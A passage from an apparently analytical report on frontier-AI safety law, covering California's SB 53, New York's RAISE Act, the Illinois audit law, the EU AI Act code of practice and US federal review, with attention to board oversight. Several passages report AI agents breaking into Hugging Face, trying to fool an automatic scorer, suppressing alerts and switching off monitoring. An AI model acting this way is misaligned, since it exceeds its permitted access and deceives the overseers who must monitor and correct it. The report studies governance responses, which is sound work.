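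The FAA must also approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers, and can ground a fleet in hours. No American authority has equivalent routine power over AI models. The FAA still approved the 737 MAX, and later failed to correct Boeing's faulty process for removing parts. A licensing regulator for AI could make similar mistakes, especially if it relied on the labs' own staff for its checks, as the FAA did with Boeing's.

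Boeing also faced less competitive pressure than the labs do. The FAA limited 737 MAX output to 38 a month until October 2025, but most airlines had little choice but to wait. Airbus, the only other large maker, had sold its comparable aircraft years ahead. Business customers can switch AI models much more easily, as Anthropic found when some of them preferred GPT-6 Astra. A lab that had to hold back its best model for 21 months would probably lose much of its business unless its rivals faced the same restriction.

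## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed the first comprehensive American safety laws for frontier AI. All three require the largest labs to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an outside audit. None of the laws gives an official powers like the FAA's to refuse approval or ground a fleet. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

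### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, including that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and the labs owned by Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX almost certainly qualify as large developers.

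The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), deals only with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. This definition would not cover the gradual harm to children that Meta settled over.

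A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and incident response. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the risk that such a model evades the company's oversight. Breaking the framework violates the law, so SB 53 turned labs' voluntary promises into legal duties.

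One of the ten subjects is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the framework. This provision does not mention the board, so a company could leave that work entirely to managers. Its directors need not approve the framework or see a model's test results before release.

The company also decides how strict the framework is. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law required only that the company publish the change and explain it.

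When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

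### Which incidents count

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrower than the name implies. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring is the only category that requires no actual harm. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

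The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused no known damage on the scale of $1 billion, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report the incident. California could reply that the agents were trying to disguise how they had obtained their answers, during a test of hacking rather than deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October fit the definition better, because agents in internal use had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

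The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported any of these events, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must each year give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the reports.

### Employees' reports to directors

SB 53's whistleblower rules do more to inform a board than its rules on frameworks do. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and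 its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

Such a channel might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman falsely told her the legal team had excused a new model from safety review. If the published framework had required the review, a safety employee who knew about this could have reported it anonymously, and the other directors would have received the report within about three months, with the company's answer to compare with it. Instead, they relied on Sutskever's second-hand memo.

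The reporting channel would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack. The staff on call on 27 June thought the test could safely continue, so they were unlikely to report a danger. Even if someone had filed a report that day, the company could lawfully have passed it to the directors weeks after the attack ended. By comparison, Boeing's managers aim to inform their board of a significant safety incident within 24 hours.

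SB 53 also does not specify who collects the reports, so the job may go to lawyers or compliance staff who answer to the chief executive. It does not require directors to discuss what they receive. The $1 million penalty does not appear to cover a failure to pass reports on, because that duty is in California's Labor Code and the penalty applies to a separate chapter of the law.

The reports may also not reach some of the people who are supposed to oversee safety. They go to the developer's directors. At OpenAI, the developer is the company, but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, should still see the reports, because he is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives. If a subsidiary of Alphabet or SpaceX trains a model, the reports may go to the subsidiary's directors but not the parent's. Anthropic's trustees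 would have to ask for the reports.

Even so, a report that reaches the directors changes their legal position. Boeing's shareholders lost their second suit partly because they could not show that the directors knew what the FAA's letters were about. Directors who received employees' warnings every quarter would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees for taking their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

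### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the company's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but as a precaution added its most extensive cyber safeguards so far, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

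The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this was not enough because the framework also required separate safeguards for a model with a high cyber rating, to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which required the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without supervision. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model, according to Fortune (2026).

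OpenAI may be right about what it meant by the rule, but it published the clarification together with the model, when the stricter reading would have caused a delay. A duty to follow one's own framework achieves little if the company can settle the meaning of its rules this way every time. Still, the complaint got OpenAI to commit publicly to one reading, which would make it harder for the company to adopt a looser one later.

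The dispute is unresolved. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, and it is unconfirmed whether the attorney general, Rob Bonta, ever took up the complaint.

### From investigation to lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta's office announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. The state's complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted letters, as quoted in The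 Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The investigation led to the lawsuit of 16 November, which is still pending. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's complaint, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers illegal business practices.

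Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only money, but in this suit, brought under older laws, the state is asking a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press. The fines are small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once.

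The state is suing both OpenAI's company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee is supposed to oversee the company's safety work. If the state wins, a court order could bind both. SB 53 contains no comparable way to make a board change how it oversees managers.

The suit is also evidence that California is willing to confront the AI industry despite depending on it financially. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). However, the state could still accept a mild settlement.

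### OpenAI asks for audits

OpenAI's position on state regulation has shifted. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. It warned that conflicting state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

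On 20 October 2026 OpenAI wrote to Newsom again, this time in support of new duties for developers. In September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards. OpenAI proposed an annual independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework and the law, and separate technical assessments when serious risks appear in training, testing or internal use. It also proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. OpenAI argued that no single switch would work for every system. Depending on the danger, a developer might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent or cut off its access to a network.

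Anthropic had sent its own proposal five days earlier. It would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent assessment confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the two proposals. Under OpenAI's plan, directors would know that a working shutdown mechanism existed and could tell managers to use it. Anthropic's plan would also work if the directors refused to act or had lost control of the managers.

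OpenAI was giving up relatively little. Illinois had already passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028, so a similar rule in California would add little to OpenAI's costs. A legal duty would also bind its competitors, and the labs make almost every costly safety measure conditional on that.

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. One of the four experts who advised on them was Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,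 Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

These are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly be the governor who signs or vetoes them. Newsom has already signed two narrower laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

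### What New York adds

New York's legislature first passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act. According to MultiState, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer had determined to pose an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer could have avoided the ban by judging the risk to be reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 replaced most of the text with California's and dropped the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and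 $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

The final version still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a statement identifying its main owners before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

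New York's regulator also has more power than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, charge the developers for its costs and write rules. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports, and SB 53 gives it very limited power to make rules. New York's office might eventually require more precise frameworks without new legislation, though nobody has tested how far its authority extends.

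The RAISE Act adds less for boards than SB 53 does. It has no section on whistleblowers and therefore no requirement to pass employees' warnings to directors.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law combines New York's 72-hour deadline with most of California's other rules. The text that passed the state Senate also kept the quarterly reports to directors. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, which advocates had pushed for without success in California and New York.

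From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

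The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior staff with enough power in charge of them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

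| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Employees' reports to directors | Every quarter | Not required | Every quarter |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

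### Evidence that managers did not write

The audit rules do not mention directors or require the auditor to meet with them. But because the company must publish the report, its managers cannot keep the main findings from the board. A director could learn from the report, for example, that safety staff lack the authority to stop a test or that the company has been skipping steps in its own framework. With such a report, OpenAI's board could have learned of problems like these without a manager deciding that it needed to know.

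Without any change in the law, a board could go further by choosing the auditor itself, receiving the full report before managers comment on it, and questioning the auditor in private. Audit committees of listed American companies already hire and supervise the accountants who check the financial statements. A legislature could require the same arrangement for safety audits by adding a sentence or two to the law.

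If such an auditor had examined OpenAI after June 2026, they could have compared the framework's rules for responding to security alerts, if it had any, with the records of 27 June, when the staff on call let the test continue. They could also have discovered the message board, even though the company's leaders had not understood its importance. An annual audit would probably have come months too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. It is better suited to exposing bad habits, such as repeatedly resuming tests before anyone has explained an alert.

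The directors would also have to respond. An independent list of where the company departed from a framework it is legally required to follow looks much more like a red flag than the general warnings about inexperienced workers and faulty parts that Boeing's directors received. A board that read such a list and did nothing would be at greater risk in a Delaware court, although shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

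How much directors can rely on an audit depends on the auditor's independence. In Illinois the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face attack, told California's Senate that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. CalMatters reports that Newsom's experts want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Anthropic suggested paying independent assessors from a pooled, state-managed fund, similar to the fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed for a supervisor inside each lab.

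There may not be enough qualified auditors either. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start left about a year and a half to build that expertise. The law also gives auditors a right to materials but does not mention interviews, and an auditor who reads only documents may miss problems that are well known to the lab's engineers.

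### Are the rules too weak?

Critics can object that these laws let a company write the rules it must follow. Even the Illinois audit confirms only that companies comply "with their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, puts it. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. In the case of GPT-6 Astra, an auditor could not have checked safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI's framework listed none. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI distinguished compliance from safety by asking for technical assessments as well as audits, but Illinois requires only the audit.

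The usual defence is that legislators do not know which safeguards work, and the labs know more than anyone else. Rules written into a statute in 2025 might already be out of date. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare them, and a company with an obviously weak one has to defend it in public. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that audits require companies to show that their processes work as intended, whereas before they only had to document them.

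That defence is strong for technical details and weaker for basic duties. A state can require companies to monitor agents during dangerous tests, and to tell directors promptly when an agent escapes, without understanding how the model works. OpenAI had suitable monitors in May 2026 but was not using them on those tests. Newsom's experts propose state minimum standards, which would leave companies free to write the rest of their frameworks. If the standards were specific enough, they would also settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex without relying on what the company says it meant.

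The fines are easier to criticize, since $1 million is trivial to any company with enough revenue to be covered. A lab that expected a new model to earn billions would not delay it to avoid such a penalty. SB 53 allows a separate fine for each violation, but it does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many. In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a busy or reluctant one could leave even a clear violation unpunished.

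A company that breaks the law may have more to fear from other consequences than from the fine. A violation can bring a subpoena, bad publicity and a shareholder suit, and a false statement about safety could also expose a listed company such as Anthropic to claims from investors. These consequences are uncertain, and SB 53's first year offers little evidence because no fine under it has become widely known. But they would affect the people who run the company as well as its finances. A director may worry more about having ignored a written warning than about a fine the company can easily pay.

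### Three states, one company

Developers also complain that they will have to comply with several states' laws at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. A lab now has to report a critical incident only to California, but from January 2027 it must also report to New York and Illinois, which set a shorter deadline. Each state has its own office and forms, and New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of administering their laws. If other states adopt laws with different definitions, safety staff could spend more of their time on paperwork.

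So far the three states' laws are similar. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and they require a developer's framework to cover nearly the same subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a large lab would find it hard to avoid them.

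The three states' laws do not contradict one another, because none forbids something that another requires. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and one audited framework can serve all three states. The duplication costs money, but the full set of duties applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Each law also lets its state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois will do so only if that standard requires independent audits. A weaker federal law could still preempt all three.

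## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

California, New York and Illinois let each lab decide whether its directors help oversee safety. The AI Act, which European Union (EU) lawmakers agreed in 2024, gives boards no specific task either, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes who in a company should oversee the risks and who should report to the board. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

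### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' wide reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated that 5 to 15 companies worldwide had such models.

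Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of these models. They must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each company that signs to writing a safety framework with measurable levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. Every framework must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it may develop, use or release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

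That last rule resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. Anthropic signed the code, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals do not pause. But Anthropic writes its own criteria for what counts as acceptable, so the rule is only as strict as those criteria. The main difference from SB 53 is that a signatory must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

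OpenAI may have fallen short of the code when it released GPT-6 Astra. The code requires a signatory's framework to at least outline the safeguards for each level of capability, including levels its models have not yet reached. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its framework listed no safeguards for that level. OpenAI could argue that its promise to add them later was a sufficient outline, or that it had given the AI Office more than it published. Whether the AI Office raised the matter is unconfirmed.

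The code also covers more incidents than the state laws do. A signatory must report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it and had already told the Commission, and Anthropic also told the Commission about its own incidents before announcing them. OpenAI therefore met the deadline easily, but the five days start only when a company recognises its model's part in an attack, so the rule could not have made staff take the warning of 27 June more seriously.

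### What the code asks of a board

Commitment 8 of the chapter covers who is responsible for systemic risk. It refers to a company's "management body", which has an executive function (setting strategy and running the business) and a supervisory function (overseeing the executives). At an American company, senior managers perform most of the executive function and the board of directors performs the supervisory function.

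The code divides the work into four responsibilities. A large company that allocates them as follows normally counts as having met this part of the commitment:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or products |
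| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including by assessing risks | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

The code lets a signatory assign oversight to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function" or to a suitable independent body. Anthropic's safety and risk committee appears to fit the first option. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, but it could fit the second. Alphabet could comply by giving the job to its audit committee. If it has done so, the AI Office should be able to find this in Alphabet's framework, where a signatory must describe how it has allocated these responsibilities.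 The AI Office receives the whole framework, but the public may see only a summary.

The executive who monitors the risks "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that create them. This would stop a lab from asking its head of research to check the research department's own work. Assurance matters even more to directors, because it makes someone responsible for telling them whether the company's safety process works. OpenAI's directors had nobody in that role in 2023, only Sutskever's second-hand memo.

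The company must also ensure that its management body oversees the resources given to everyone with one of these responsibilities. The code lists staff, money, "access to information and knowledge", and computing power. It sets no minimum for any of them and requires only that they be appropriate to the risk. But those responsible for oversight are also entitled to resources, so the AI Office could also consider Not For Private Gain's complaint that OpenAI's committee lacks supporting staff.

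The final part of the commitment is for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs of one, which are examples rather than separate duties, include staff who can challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys in which employees are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

Commitment 8 covers a board's work in more detail than any of the three state laws, but it does little for directors who disagree with the chief executive. Directors do not have to approve a release, know anything about AI or be told of an incident within a set time. The commitment does not protect them, or the person who gives them assurance, from dismissal. The board committee does not have to consist of outsiders. Elon Musk could fill one at xAI with people he chose and replace them if they objected to a model.

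The code may be more useful for showing regulators what a board did. Before release, a signatory must prepare a report on the model that explains why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed. If OpenAI followed the code, the AI Office should know how OpenAI made its decision on Astra, and probably whether the committee took part. The summary that a company may have to publish covers only the risks and safeguards, so the public still doesn't know this.

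### Who signed, and what difference it makes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that accepted the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with boards, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

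Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The refusal did not exempt Meta from the Act.

If a company signs the code, the European Commission focuses on whether the company follows it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

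Meta might therefore have to tell the AI Office what it has in place of a board committee for systemic risk. Its audit and privacy committee may already do this work. If the AI Office insisted on an answer, Meta would have gained little on governance by refusing to sign the code.

Signatories can withdraw at any time. A lab that found the code's limits on development too strict could leave and argue that the Act itself requires less. It would then face more questions and would also have to explain its reasons to customers and investors.

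### Powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. That year, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

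The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't settle its concerns, it can formally request documents and information. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. Refusing to provide information can bring a fine even if the company has broken no other rule.

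Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can act when the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

The access can be much deeper than what OpenAI granted its outside assessors in November. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It must also check whether its experts have had contracts with any developer in the past year, whereas Illinois's auditors will work for the company they examine.

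If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers are better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than with a weak board. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request compliance with the rules on documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but not with the article on systemic risk, on which Commitment 8 rests. As the text stands, the Commission could fine a lab whose directors oversaw nothing, but it would probably need alarming evaluation results before it could request a change. The Commission could also obtain a change by agreement. If a company offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding. The code counts governance among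 the ways of reducing risk, so a lab could promise a better-staffed committee, much as OpenAI made promises about its board to California and Delaware.

### Too late to stop a release?

Critics object that the EU can act only after a company puts a model on the market. The day OpenAI released Astra, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) described the Commission's powers as "post-market powers rather than gates". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect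 Europeans. Will they?*.

The critics are right that the EU does not require a lab to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. A signatory to the code of practice only has to submit its report on a model by the time of release, and can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later if the AI Office agrees. Customers can therefore start using a model before anyone at the Commission has read the report.

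But the July regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. To stop a release, it would have to learn of the danger before the launch. An employee or a director could alert it through the AI Office's new whistleblower tool.

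It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never sells, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's commitments under the code cover models it is developing or using, but the code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act. If the Act does not cover an unsold model, breaking the code's rules on it might have no legal consequence. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. Google had also disclosed that month that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test. The Commission's position would protect the public better, but no court has yet had to rule on it.

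### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

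The European Commission sent questions about safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in October and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

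The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not mention boards. The AI Office may still have asked about boards, since Mätzler reports additional questions on the article that covers systemic risk.

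According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said competition created a clear danger that companies would release products they had not tested enough, a concern the labs' critics share. She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission has not publicly tried to enforce that view against Astra, and no fine or forced withdrawal under these powers is widely known.

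Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its stronger powers, but it may struggle to use them quickly. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. The office also waited months for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A legal right to inspect a model may be of little use if the US government forbids the company to share it.

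The Commission also has reason to fear the consequences of acting. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission does not depend on a lab's investors or staff, but withdrawing a leading American model could start a trade dispute and deprive European businesses of a product they use.

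## Federal action and proposed laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law written for frontier AI, so no official can require a lab to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change that, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. The proposals differ mainly in which outsider could overrule a lab's board and how early.

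### Review without a veto

Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its broad release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to The Next Web. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

The government examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said officials had not reported anything the company needed to change. OpenAI did not need their approval to release the model. A review like this helps a board if the agencies find a danger that the lab's own testers missed and the directors hear about it. If directors hear only that officials raised no objection, they may mistake that for approval.

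The government has also used export controls, a cruder tool. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, in The News International, reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and resumed on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals. They can stop access to a model, but they don't give a board a safety standard to meet.

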